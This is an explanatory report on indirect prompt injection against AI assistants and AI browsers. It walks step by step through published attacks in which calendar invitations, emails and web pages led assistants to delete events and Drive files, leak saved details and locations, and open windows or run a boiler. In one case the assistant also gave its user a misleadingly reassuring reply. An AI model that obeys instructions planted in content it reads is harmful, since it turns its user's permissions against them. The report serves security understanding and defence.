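# Prompt injection attacks that make AI assistants delete data, reveal locations or operate smart home devices

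## How text from a stranger can direct an AI assistant

An AI assistant answers a person's questions and carries out tasks for them on a computer or phone. It is built on a large language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what text should follow. The first chatbots could only reply, but current assistants can also search, and often change, connected apps such as a mailbox, calendar, file store or smart home system. In August, for example, Google (2026) added a version of its Gemini assistant to its workplace chat service, where users can ask it to search their Gmail, Drive and Calendar or schedule a meeting.

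Other people write much of what is in a user's email and calendar. Anyone who knows an address can send an email to it, and an outsider's invitation can appear on a calendar without its owner doing anything. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in content that the assistant reads, and the assistant then follows them. David C gives an example from recruitment in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A firm uses a model to score CVs against its requirements. A candidate with no access to the firm's system hides a line in their CV instructing the model to approve it, and the model does.

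### From a question to a tool call

A language model cannot open a calendar by itself, so the software around it does. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the process. The software sends the model a list of tools, with each tool's name, what it does and the details it requires. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request instead of ordinary prose. This request, known as a tool call, names the tool and fills in the details, such as which event to delete. The software executes the call and adds the result to the model's next input, and the model then either answers the user or makes another call. The context is all the text in that input, including the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and whatever the tools have returned.

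*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on Gemini in early 2025 through calendar invitations, emails and shared files. At the time, a central model called the orchestrator took the user's request, planned a series of tasks and handed each one to an agent for a particular app, such as Google Calendar, Gmail or Google Home. Each agent had its own tools. The calendar agent could list, create, change and delete events.

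Google had restricted this arrangement in two ways. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent's working context stayed private, so the orchestrator received only the agent's output. Both rules aim to keep a problem in one app from spreading to others. But if the output is a list of event titles, the orchestrator receives whatever a stranger wrote in them.

### One stream of text

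The user's question and the stranger's title are now in the same context. Developers mark where the user's words and a tool's output begin, and they train models to give the user's words more authority. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) points out that the application can already identify where each piece of text came from, but a defender cannot count on the model to work this out from the content.

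Older technologies had the same problem. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the telephone network once carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a person whistling the right tone could operate the switch. Phone companies fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. Databases were vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form. Programmers can prevent this by writing queries so that the database never interprets the user's input as a command.

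David C argues that language models have no place to put such a barrier. A database processes commands and data differently, whereas a model only predicts what comes next from the text so far. He therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into misusing them. Ordinary confused deputies can be repaired, but he thinks developers can only make this one less likely to go wrong and limit the damage when it does.

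Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) goes slightly too far in saying that these systems have "no ability to separate trusted commands from untrusted data". In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built classifiers that use the internal activity of several models to estimate which role, such as user or tool output, each model has assigned to a passage. They trained the classifiers on identical web text wrapped in different role labels, so that the classifiers could learn only what the label contributed. The classifiers identified roles well in correctly labelled conversations, which shows that the models register some difference between roles. When label and style disagreed, though, style had more influence than the label. Text that sounded like a user's request registered mostly as the user's, even when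 it was labelled as tool output.

Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate also rose with the measured confusion, from 2% at the lowest level to 70% at the highest. This is a correlation, but the researchers could measure the confusion before the model began its answer.

However, models often resist injected commands. In one of the same study's tests, all but one of the models ignored a standard injected command at least 98% of the time. Ye and his co-authors suggest that a model might recognise that the text came from a tool and carries no authority, whatever its wording. Or it might recognise a familiar kind of attack from its training, in which case its resistance depends heavily on the wording. They think current models mostly do the second, and cite human testers who broke through defences that had near-perfect benchmark scores. If they are right, a good score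 against known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

The order of instructions also seems to matter. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) reports tests that placed conflicting instructions inside realistic text, such as a long operator prompt, a user's request and a file returned by a tool. Models followed the later instruction more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. A tool's result reaches the model after the question that prompted it. If the finding carries over to commercial assistants, instructions in an invitation are more likely to be followed because they arrive last.

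### Where the idea came from

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that an attacker could leave instructions wherever a model was likely to retrieve them, without ever communicating with the model. Until early 2023, most work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They tested the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and on test applications of their own. Text on a web page, invisible to the person viewing it, could steer the chat panel beside the page.

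They compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code, since the text could influence whether and how the model called other services. They listed personal assistants that read email, look up private data and send messages among the likely targets. Such products barely existed then, but by the time Nassi and his co-authors ran their experiments two years later, Google's assistant could do most of these things and also control heating.

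### From a calendar question to a deleted event

One example from the Gemini study shows the whole path from a stranger's text to the assistant's action. The researchers used their own accounts, and the user only asked what was on the calendar that week.

1. The attacker sends the user a meeting invitation with instructions for the assistant in its title. Google Calendar adds the event.
2. Some time later, the user asks the assistant to read out the week's events.
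3. The orchestrator passes the task to the calendar agent, which calls its tool for listing events.
4. The tool returns the list. The attacker's title enters the context along with the titles of the real meetings.
5. The model works out its next step from everything in the context, treats the title as an instruction and issues a tool call to delete an event.
6. The calendar carries out the call, because the user has given the assistant permission to manage events.

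The attacker did not steal a password or break into an account. In LLM-based agents generally, harm can come from a combination of individually authorised actions, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), a review of 116 papers. The assistant is allowed to read the calendar and delete events, so a check on either permission alone would find nothing wrong.

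Many of the Gemini attacks also used a delayed trigger, in which the assistant carries out the injected instruction when the user next replies instead of immediately. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) credits this technique to the researcher Johann Rehberger.

### What the attacker needs

Nassi and colleagues report that the attacker needs the victim's email address, an invitation that reaches the victim's calendar, and a routine question from the victim to the assistant. A laptop was enough to run the attack, and repeating it on another person takes one more invitation. The researchers wrote the paper partly to show how little an attacker needs. Many in industry had assumed that attacks on language models require specialist training, racks of processors or inside knowledge of the system.

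Even the email address is not always necessary, since text can reach an assistant in the notifications that messaging apps put on a phone.

The invitation is the requirement that users can control most. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* lists three settings. Under "From everyone", any invitation sent directly to the user's address appears on the calendar automatically. Under "Only if the sender is known", it appears automatically if the sender is in the user's contacts, belongs to the same organisation or has interacted with the user before; other invitations arrive as emails. Under "When I respond to the invitation in email", the event stays off the calendar until the user responds.

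The first setting is the default, according to Oliveira (2025), in *How to Prevent Spam Events on Your Google Calendar*, a notice for Brown University users. Nassi and his co-authors suppose that most people have never changed it, which is a reasonable guess about any default, though they give no figures. They add that people may avoid the second setting because Google warns that it can reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts.

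Brown University's *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators* announces that the university is switching everyone's calendar setting to "Only if the sender is known", though users can switch back. The university made the change because scammers were getting past its email filters and placing fake events with malicious links on people's calendars, not because of concerns about AI assistants. Captain (2026), in *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk*, addresses the risk involving assistants and recommends the strictest setting.

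Both stricter settings work best against people the user has never dealt with. An acquaintance is "known" by definition. A colleague shares the user's organisation, a spouse is in the contacts, and a former friend probably still counts as someone the user once wrote to. The strictest setting requires the user to respond first, but people generally respond to an invitation from their boss. Acquaintances also have more use for someone's location or an open window than a stranger sending spam does. The Gemini researchers' list of possible attackers starts with a boss or spouse trying to find out where someone is, and elsewhere they mention a former friend who wants a window open.

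An invitation that the settings keep off the calendar still arrives in the mailbox, which is also a connected app. The researchers ran some of their attacks through the subject line of an email, with no calendar event. Since August 2026 users have also been able to block a sender in Google's calendar, which removes the current event and stops new invitations from that person, but they have to notice the event first.

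### Zero clicks, one click or half a click

Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" when the victim does not have to do anything, and "one-click" when the victim must take one step, typically opening a link. Zero-click attacks are the most feared because victims cannot prevent them by being careful. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, a trade-press report on the Gemini study, Doyle (2025) described the attack as working "without a single click".

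The researchers called their attacks "1/2-click". They acknowledged that the victim has to ask the assistant about meetings or emails, which makes the attack one-click, but argued that people do this so often, several times a day, that it is close to zero-click in practice. On their scale for user interaction, however, a true zero-click attack earns 3 points and one that depends on a frequent, ordinary request earns 2. They gave nearly all of their attacks a 2.

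Doyle's phrase is accurate in the narrow sense that the victim never clicks on anything the attacker sent. The attack is not strictly zero-click, though, because the user has to ask the assistant a question, and a delayed trigger also requires a second message. This distinction hardly matters for someone who asks an assistant about their calendar every morning, but someone who never does so is safe from this version of the attack. The standard advice about not opening things from strangers is little use to either of them, because users set off the attack by asking their own assistant a question.

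A real zero-click version would need an assistant that runs its model on incoming content without anyone asking. Apple Intelligence, for example, already does this when it summarises message notifications as they arrive. Nassi and his co-authors named it as a likely setting for future attacks but did not demonstrate one.

### Data, location and devices

A stranger who controls an assistant can make it do anything its tools allow. The Gemini study covers 14 scenarios, including spam, abusive speech, theft of email subject lines and live video streaming of the user. Deleting data, revealing locations and operating smart home devices need separate definitions because they involve different tools and cause different kinds of damage.

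An assistant deletes or alters data when it removes, changes or adds something in the user's records, such as a calendar event or a file, against the user's wishes. This includes adding a fake meeting to the user's calendar.

A location is disclosed when someone else learns where the user or the user's device is, whether they learn only the town or the street address. An assistant can disclose a location without stating it, because making the phone open a web page can be enough to reveal roughly where the phone is.

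An assistant operates a device by sending a command to a physical appliance. In the Gemini study, the appliances were an apartment's window, boiler and lights. The user can reverse each of these actions fairly easily, but only after noticing it, and an open window may let in a burglar before then.

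## Demonstrations that deleted or altered calendar events and files

In the simplest of these demonstrations, from the Gemini study, an assistant deletes a meeting. Much of the evidence on locations and smart home devices comes from the same study, so its methods matter for those topics too.

### How the researchers ran the Gemini study

Nassi and colleagues published the study in August 2025. They attacked the web version of Gemini, its mobile app, and Google Assistant, a voice assistant that Gemini also powers. They tested the versions the public was using at the time, which ran models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash. Google has since replaced those models.

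The researchers sorted their 14 scenarios by how much the attacker's text affected. In the most limited class, it changed only what the assistant said during one conversation. In the others, it made the assistant alter its long-term memory of the user, misuse the tools of the app the user had asked about, start the agent for another app, or launch separate programs on an Android phone, such as Zoom or the web browser.

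The researchers say they filmed all 14 scenarios, but they describe running only 11 as their own experiments. Those 11 include every scenario that involves deleted events, a location or a household appliance. For disinformation, they rely on an earlier demonstration by Rehberger. They present phishing as an extension of their spam test, in which Gemini recommended a crowdfunding project and linked to it. They argue that an attacker could turn their theft of email data into a worm, a program that spreads itself from one victim to the next, but they did not build one.

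The researchers attacked only their own accounts, so the person playing the victim knew about the attack in advance. This matters most for the delayed triggers, which often depended on the user thanking the assistant. Many people do thank assistants, but the study did not observe any unsuspecting users.

The main evidence is a set of videos, available through the website that Nassi, Cohen and Yair made for the study. The videos show that the attacks were possible on products in public use, but not how often they succeeded or how many attempts each one took. A language model can respond differently to the same text each time, so a recording of one success could come from an attack that nearly always works or from one that usually fails.

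The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes and met them online on 6 March. They agreed to wait, and more than five months passed before publication.

In June, Google asked the researchers to include a statement in the paper. The statement describes the techniques as "theoretical", but also credits the researchers with helping Google "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack". "Theoretical" is an odd description because the techniques were filmed on a working product, but Google may have meant that it knew of no real attacker using them. Google said it had fixed the problems before the paper came out.

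### A random meeting disappears

In the calendar test, a question about the week's events led Gemini to delete one of the user's other upcoming events at random. The paper's screenshots show Gemini deleting the event after the user thanks it, so this is one of the attacks with a delayed trigger.

Gemini left the attacker's invitation in place. If the user asked about the same week in a new conversation, the assistant would presumably read the title again and might delete another event. The researchers do not report trying this or trying to clear a whole calendar.

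The attack needed access only to the calendar. The user's question had already started the calendar agent, which could delete events as well as list them. The attacker did not need to start another agent, so Google's restriction on doing so did not prevent the attack. An attack that opened a window, by contrast, had to use text from the calendar to make the orchestrator start the Google Home agent. A read-only calendar agent could not have deleted anything, but it would also have been less useful, since users want help with rescheduling.

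The researchers also used the same method to make Gemini add events to the calendar. A stranger can already put an event on many calendars by sending an invitation, but an event that the assistant creates would presumably appear as the user's own, with no unfamiliar sender to raise suspicion. Nassi and his co-authors point out that the user might then turn up to a meeting that does not exist. A few months later, other researchers found a more damaging use for the assistant's ability to create events.

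### A new event that exposed private meetings

Miggo, an application security company, described its attack on Gemini in January 2026. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) quotes at length from the report by Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in the event's description. The instructions had no effect until the user asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they were free on Saturday.

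Gemini then read the calendar, including the event description the attacker had written. It summarised all the user's meetings on a particular day, private ones included, and created a new event with the summary in its description. It told the user only that the time slot was free.

Miggo's attack got the data out by creating an event, without leaving the calendar app, which people share with others. In the Gemini study, the researchers had taken the titles of six meetings by making the phone's browser open a web address that contained them. That method worked only on Android phones and required the assistant to launch a second app.

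The Hacker News, a security news site, reported Miggo's finding alongside one from the security company Praetorian, which had extracted an assistant's standing instructions by making it encode them and write them into form fields. Praetorian concluded that any field, log or file an assistant can write to might carry data out. Permission to create calendar events can therefore have the same effect as permission to send email if someone else can read the events, though it sounds harmless by comparison.

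Whether the attacker could read the new event depended on the calendar's sharing settings. Eliyahu wrote that it was visible to the attacker "in many enterprise calendar configurations". SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* omits this condition and states that the attacker could access the event. Many workplaces let colleagues see one another's calendars but hide the details of meetings marked private, and Gemini had copied those details into an event without that protection. This suggests that a colleague would have been better placed to use the attack than a stranger, who might have been able to send the invitation but not read the new event.

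Eliyahu also emphasised that the instructions looked like requests a user might reasonably make. They did harm only because the assistant used its own permissions to carry them out for someone other than the user. A filter that searches for suspicious phrases would flag little in them. This fits the finding by Ye and his co-authors that a text's style influenced models more than its label did.

Miggo has a commercial interest in concluding that older security methods are inadequate, but Google confirmed that the attack was possible and fixed the flaw. The published accounts give no success rate for the attack.

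### A tidy-up email and a Google Drive

The largest deletion involved files. *From Inbox to Wipeout* (Rousseau, December 2025) describes an attack on Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's built-in assistant can carry out tasks on websites and in connected apps. In Rousseau's test, it could read the user's Gmail and move, rename and delete files in their Google Drive.

The user asked Comet to check their email and complete their recent organisation tasks. One email was from the attacker but looked like a friendly note from a colleague. It politely asked for several housekeeping jobs, including deleting files of certain types and any that were not in a folder. Comet treated these jobs as part of its task and moved the files to the trash without asking the user to confirm.

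The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack could wipe the "entire Google Drive contents", which goes further than Rousseau's description. She says the email targeted particular kinds of files, and she thinks it worked partly for that reason, since a model that would refuse to delete all of someone's documents may agree to clear out loose files. The loss would then depend on how the user organizes their Drive, and could range from a few old installers to nearly everything for someone who never uses folders.

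Rousseau's screenshot shows the deleted files in Google Drive's trash, from which a user can normally restore them. She also compares the attack to the one on Sony Pictures in 2014, but in that attack malicious software permanently destroyed data and left computers unusable. She recommends preventing AI browsers from emptying the trash without approval. An attack that emptied it would be much more serious, but she does not report that Comet did this.

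She attributes Comet's compliance to the email's tone. From analysing the "attack runs", she concludes that agents are less likely to object when tasks arrive as polite, orderly steps. Politeness may well help, but this is only a guess, because she reports no comparison with a blunter version of the same email. She also does not say how many runs there were. The academic study she cites in support measured how politeness affected ChatGPT-4o's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and she acknowledges that it did not address agents' behaviour.

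Rousseau's employer, Straiker, sells products for testing and monitoring AI agents, and her post ends by inviting readers to contact the company. Straiker therefore has a reason to present the danger vividly. This incentive would matter less if Perplexity had confirmed the result, as Google did for Miggo. Neither Rousseau nor The Hacker News reports a response from Perplexity, and Rousseau does not say whether Straiker contacted Perplexity before publishing.

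According to the same Hacker News article, Perplexity had patched Comet against HashJack, an attack in which the security company Cato Networks placed instructions after the "#" in a web address. There is no comparable public record of a fix for the Drive attack. The available evidence supports the claim that Comet deleted files in this way at least once in late 2025, but it does not show how reliably the attack worked or whether it still does.

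### Other AI browsers

In August 2026, researchers from the security company Zenity presented further attacks at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. One of the researchers, Stav Cohen, had co-authored the Gemini study. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that they tested Comet, Google Chrome with Gemini, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Anthropic's Claude browser extension. They placed their instructions in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts.

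In Chrome, prompt injection attacks made Gemini delete Amazon Web Services instances, which are virtual servers rented from Amazon. A business may run its website on one, and deleting it can destroy any data the owner has not saved elsewhere. In Atlas, the agent made a user's private code repositories on GitHub public, and the Claude extension added files to a user's Google Drive.

These results show that an assistant can do a much wider range of damage when it works through a browser. The calendar agent in the 2025 study could delete events because Google had given it a tool to do so. An AI browser can operate websites much as its user does, so it may be able to delete anything the user can delete on a website.

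Comet was open to an even more serious attack because it could write to files on the computer. In a live demonstration, a malicious calendar invitation let an attacker take full control of a PC in about five seconds. Perplexity has since fixed that flaw. But according to SC Media, Google was the only one of the five companies to patch everything Zenity reported. The others said they could not reproduce some of the flaws, already knew about them or did not consider them worth fixing.

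### How much changed, and who would notice

The three attacks described in most detail differ in what a user would see afterwards and what they could do about it.

| Demonstration | What changed | What the user might notice | How far they could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event deletion (Nassi and colleagues) | One upcoming event, chosen at random | A gap in the calendar, or the attacker's odd invitation | Fully, if they remember the event in time |
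| Meeting summary (Security Boulevard) | One new event, with details of a day's meetings | An event they did not create | They could delete the event, but not what the attacker had read |
| Drive deletion (Rousseau) | Loose files and certain file types, number not given | Missing files, or a full trash folder | Largely, while the files remain in the trash |

The attacks that affected more data did not necessarily do more damage. Comet moved the most data, but the user could probably recover all of it. Miggo's attack only added a calendar event, but its effect could not be undone once someone had read the summary.

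Nassi and his co-authors count a deleted meeting as easy to reverse because the user can reschedule it. That is true of most meetings if the user notices the deletion beforehand, but restoring the event doesn't help once the user has missed the meeting. A missing entry is hard to notice because people use calendars to look up what they don't remember.

The attacker's invitation is easier to spot because it sits on the calendar with a strange title, but the user may not see it either. Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* explains that only five events appear on screen, so a sixth stays hidden behind a "Show more" button while Gemini still reads it. In Miggo's attack, the reassuring reply gave the user even less reason to check the calendar.

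The Drive user, by contrast, asked for their files to be tidied, so they expect some to have moved. They could mistake a shorter file list for a job well done until they need one of the missing files.

### Was the Drive deletion an injection?

The Drive attack is also harder to classify because the user had told Comet to find tasks in their email and do them, so the attacker's instructions could be mistaken for one of those tasks. In both calendar attacks the user only wanted information, so deleting a meeting or copying private ones was clearly not part of the request.

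The Hacker News states that the attack relies on neither a prompt injection nor a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to break its own safety rules. Rousseau attributes the deletion to "excessive agency", which she defines as an assistant going far beyond what the user explicitly asked, but in a caption in the same post she calls the email a "hidden prompt injection".

The request itself is arguably to blame. An assistant asked to complete the tasks in someone's inbox has to take instructions from emails, most of which are written by other people. Even a model that could perfectly distinguish its user's words from a tool's output might have deleted the files, because the user had sent it to the inbox for instructions. A new human assistant might make the same mistake.

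The email was an indirect prompt injection in the usual sense, because an attacker with no access to the Drive decided which files would be deleted. The user had asked for their own tasks to be done, which did not include a stranger's request to delete files. A sensible human assistant would look at who sent the email and would probably check before deleting anything. The email still counts as an injection even though it was politely worded and the user could have read it, since the same is true of a calendar invitation.

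The Drive deletion is therefore best described as an injection that an overly broad request made easier. It was not a jailbreak, as The Hacker News reported, but the publication was wrong to say that it was not an injection.

The choice of term affects which defences look promising. Rousseau recommends that agents treat instructions in emails as untrusted and validate them before acting. An assistant asked only to summarise an inbox could ignore such instructions altogether, but one asked to do the tasks in it would need to judge which senders may assign which tasks. Her other main proposal, requiring the user's approval for each destructive action, does not require knowing where an instruction came from. Whichever term is used, it would have given the user a chance to stop the deletion if they read the request before approving it.

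Rousseau does not report testing how much the broad request contributed. Researchers could do this by leaving the same email in the inbox and asking Comet only to summarise the new messages. If Comet still deleted the files, the email alone would be enough to cause the deletion. If it did not, users could avoid this particular attack by being more careful about what they delegate.

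## Demonstrations that disclosed a user's location

An assistant can reveal three kinds of information about a user's location. A device's network address shows roughly where the device is at that moment. Details the assistant has saved about the user, or emails in their inbox, may include a home town or street address, though these could be years out of date. Calendar entries show where the user plans to be. Researchers have extracted all three kinds since early 2025, but the locations they obtained were usually no more precise than a town or city.

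### Locating a phone from a web request

In the Gemini study, Nassi and colleagues located a phone by making Gemini open a web page in the phone's browser. The researchers controlled the page's server, which recorded the phone's IP address. They used a calendar invitation with a delayed trigger, as in the event deletion.

Every web server receives the IP address of the device requesting a page, because it sends the page to that address. The address itself contains no location, but companies keep databases that match ranges of addresses to places. A lookup usually gives a town or a district of a city. Nassi and his co-authors call this level of detail "the neighborhood or town". They report locating the device this way, but not how far the estimate was from its true position.

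The estimate can be badly wrong. A VPN routes a person's internet traffic through its own servers, so the phone appears to be wherever the server is, which may be another country. Mobile networks often send many customers' traffic through a few shared gateways, so a phone on mobile data can appear to be in a city its owner has never visited. Home and office Wi-Fi tends to give better results. The method is therefore least reliable when the victim is out, which is probably when a jealous partner most wants to use it.

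An attacker who lives with the victim, however, may not need a database. If the IP address in the log matches the household's own connection, the phone was almost certainly at home. An employer could recognise the office network in the same way. Either attacker could use this otherwise rough method to establish whether someone is where they are supposed to be.

The attacker gets one location reading, when the victim unknowingly triggers the attack by talking to the assistant. A new conversation might trigger it again, as with the event deletion. The victim has a fair chance of noticing because the browser opens on the phone's screen. In the test, the page also started downloading a file. The attack worked only on Android, as did the theft of meeting titles.

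In June 2026, SafeBreach said that after Google's first round of fixes, attackers could once again locate victims by their network address, among other things. It did not describe a separate test of the location attack.

### Gemini's saved details

A web request reveals a phone's IP address only if the phone itself makes the request. Many assistants fetch web pages from their developer's servers instead, so the attacker's log records the address of a machine in a data centre. To learn anything about the user in that case, the attacker has to make the assistant include the information in the request.

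In 2025, Liv Matan, a researcher at the security company Tenable, found two flaws in Gemini that exposed location data. Both involved "saved information", the facts that Gemini keeps about a user between conversations, such as their name, job and location.

Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes a flaw in the tool that Gemini used to read live web pages. A web address can contain extra text besides the site's name. The researchers made Gemini add the user's saved information to the address of a page on their own server, which received the information as soon as Gemini requested the page. Gemini did not ask the user to confirm the request, and its reply did not have to contain anything suspicious.

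Google had already restricted simpler ways of getting data out, such as links and images in Gemini's answers. Gemini also refused the researchers' first attempt with the browsing tool. According to Tenable's *The Trifecta*, a blog post covering both flaws, they succeeded after learning from the app's display of Gemini's reasoning how it called the tool. They found their mock victim's details in the server's log.

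This flaw let Gemini send the data to an attacker, but the attacker still had to get the instruction to Gemini by some other route, such as a web page that the user asked it to summarise. The server log is good evidence that Gemini would send the data once it had the instruction, but it does not show how easily a stranger could have delivered one.

Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* describes the other flaw, which let an attacker give instructions to a version of Gemini that used people's Google search history to tailor its answers. A malicious web page could make a visitor's browser send Google searches containing the attacker's instructions, which were then saved in the visitor's search history. When the visitor later chatted with Gemini, it followed the instructions and replied with a link containing the visitor's saved information. Clicking the link sent the information to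 the attacker.

The victim therefore had to visit the attacker's page, talk to this version of Gemini afterwards and click a link in its reply. Tenable's claim that planting instructions this way takes "almost no social engineering" seems overstated, since an attacker would usually need a lure to bring a particular person to the page. The click may be less of an obstacle, because Nassi and colleagues argue that people trust a link more when Google's own assistant presents it than when it comes in an email or text message.

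Google has fixed both flaws. Tenable rated the flaw in the browsing tool as more serious, which makes sense because it did not require a click.

It is less clear how precise a location either flaw could expose. Tenable's published example for the browsing tool gives a city. Tenable also mentions the user's location separately from their saved information, but doesn't explain where Gemini got it or how detailed it was. If it came from something the user once told the assistant, it would be only as accurate as that remark, and could be out of date if the user had since moved.

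### Copilot, Claude and Grok

Researchers obtained similar details from three other assistants in 2026. In January, Varonis' *Reprompt* described an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers. When the victim clicked a link to Copilot's real website, Copilot ran a prompt contained in the link as if the victim had typed it. That prompt sent Copilot to the attacker's server, which replied with further instructions.

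The server requested information in stages: the user's local time, their city and country, whatever else Copilot had learned about them and a summary of their last conversation. The exchange continued even if the user closed the Copilot tab. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the researchers obtained the target's name, location and details of specific events from their chat history.

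The attack did not need a connected app. It is a borderline case of indirect prompt injection because the first instruction arrived in the user's own message box, although the later ones came from web content in the usual way. Varonis suggests that an attacker could also ask where the user lives or what holidays they have planned. An assistant could answer only if the user had discussed these things with it, but many people use assistants to plan trips. Microsoft has patched the flaw.

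Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI security, describes Ayush Paul's test of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Anthropic had anticipated attacks like the one on Gemini's browsing tool, so it let Claude open a web address only if the user had entered it or Claude's search tool had returned it. An injected instruction therefore could not make Claude open a newly composed address containing personal details.

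The rule had one exception, which let Claude follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site where the sequence of links Claude followed spelled out the user's name, home city and employer, letter by letter. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links. The original rule was strict and did not depend on the model recognising an attack, but it still failed because the choice of links can also convey information.

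Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026) describes an attack on Grok, xAI's assistant. When a user asked Grok to summarise a web page, the attacker could obtain the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and conversation history without the user clicking anything. The researchers reported the flaw to xAI in June and withheld the full details because the company had not acted by late August. This was responsible, but it makes their result harder for others to check.

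Not mentioning where they live only partly protects users, because an assistant may already know their rough location. In 2024, Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* reported that xAI had started adding each user's name, handle and region to Grok's context. The region could be as broad as the United States, which would help an attacker choose targets but not find anyone.

A stranger can seldom find someone from their city alone, but Paul's test also disclosed the person's name and employer. Together, these details might lead a stranger to an office where the person can be found on most weekdays.

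### Street addresses and future plans

A user's mailbox and calendar tend to contain more exact locations. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that writes reports from many sources. The attacker sends the victim an email, and the victim later asks Deep Research to review the day's messages. In Radware's example, the attacker wants an employee's name and address, which are in a message from the human resources department.

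The attack worked only if the user had connected their Gmail account to ChatGPT. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* explains that the data left from OpenAI's cloud systems, where security software on the victim's computer or company network could not detect it. The attacker's log would not have contained the victim's network address, so the attacker could have learned a location only from the contents of the email.

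A street address is the most precise location that any of these attacks sought. It shows where someone lived when the email was written, not where they are now. It may also belong to someone other than the user. For example, an attack on one person in human resources could expose the home addresses of colleagues who have never used an AI assistant.

A calendar can reveal where someone will be, which most other location data can't. An entry for a medical appointment may give the building and the hour days in advance, which would let another person get there first. But calendars record plans, and people cancel appointments or join meetings by video.

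The calendar demonstrations showed that attackers could obtain this information, though the researchers did not set out to learn locations from it. Nassi and colleagues took the titles of six meetings, but they had given their test meetings generic names, so the titles revealed no places. Miggo's attack, also covered in Willing's *A Google Calendar Invite, a Hidden Prompt* (2026), copied a summary of a day's meetings into a new event. Either attack would reveal a good deal about a real person's movements if their meeting titles included details such as the name of a clinic, but very little if the titles were more like "Lunch with Sam".

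### The phone's precise position

Phones can also use satellites and nearby Wi-Fi networks to work out their position to within a few metres. A limited search found no 2026 demonstration in which prompt injection disclosed this kind of location.

The web page in the Gemini study could not have collected the device's precise position unnoticed, because browsers ask the user for permission before they give it to a website. Every website does receive the network address automatically. An attacker who wants the precise position would need either the user's consent in the browser or an assistant that already has access to it.

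Some assistants may well have that access, since people ask them for directions and places to eat nearby. Nassi and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide instructions in a restaurant's online listing, which Gemini would read when a user asked for nearby suggestions. They worried that this could lead to the same outcomes as their calendar attacks, but they did not test it. An assistant answering such a request may have a much better estimate of the user's position than a network address provides. The lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that such an attack would fail.

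### Who would want a rough location

The Gemini researchers give a boss, a spouse and a colleague as examples of people who might try to locate someone. Even without a street address, the name of a town may be enough to contradict the story of an employee who has called in sick or a husband who has said he is at a conference in Leeds.

It may also be enough to contradict a true account of where someone is. A husband who is in Leeds could appear to be in Manchester because of how his mobile network routes its traffic. A suspicious partner might not know that this happens, or might not believe it, and in a controlling relationship a wrong location could be as dangerous as a correct one.

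Prompt injection is a poor way for a partner to follow someone's movements, because it gives a single approximate location and depends on the victim using a particular assistant. Many partners already have better options. Someone who can pick up the victim's phone may be able to turn on location sharing, and a small tracking device in a bag or car gives precise positions all day.

The attacker never has to touch the phone or be near the victim, which would matter most to someone who has lost that kind of access, such as a former partner. The calendar setting that admits only known senders may not block a former partner.

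A former partner is also the attacker who could do the most harm with the name of a town. Someone who has moved to escape an abuser may depend on the abuser not knowing the new town. The abuser would already know an old home city stored in an assistant's saved information, but the phone's current network address could reveal the new town.

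## Demonstrations that operated smart home devices

In three further tests from the Gemini study, the assistant operated appliances in a real apartment. This changed the victim's surroundings directly, whereas a leaked location does harm only if someone acts on it.

### Three tests in a Tel Aviv apartment

Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes the results in a new apartment in Tel Aviv. Without the residents asking, the lights went out, the shutters over four living room and kitchen windows rolled up, and a connected boiler came on.

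Nassi and colleagues used the same method as in the event deletion, but with the Gemini mobile app, which operated the smart home device when the user thanked it for listing their meetings. They used a separate invitation for each device, although Android Authority attributes all three effects to a single one.

Accounts of the light test differ. According to a caption in the paper, Gemini turned the lights on, but Nassi, Cohen and Yair write on the study's website that it turned the light off, as Wired also reports. The text that the paper prints for this test doesn't resolve this because it is a copy of the text for the window test. These are probably editing mistakes, but they make the light test the least well documented of the three.

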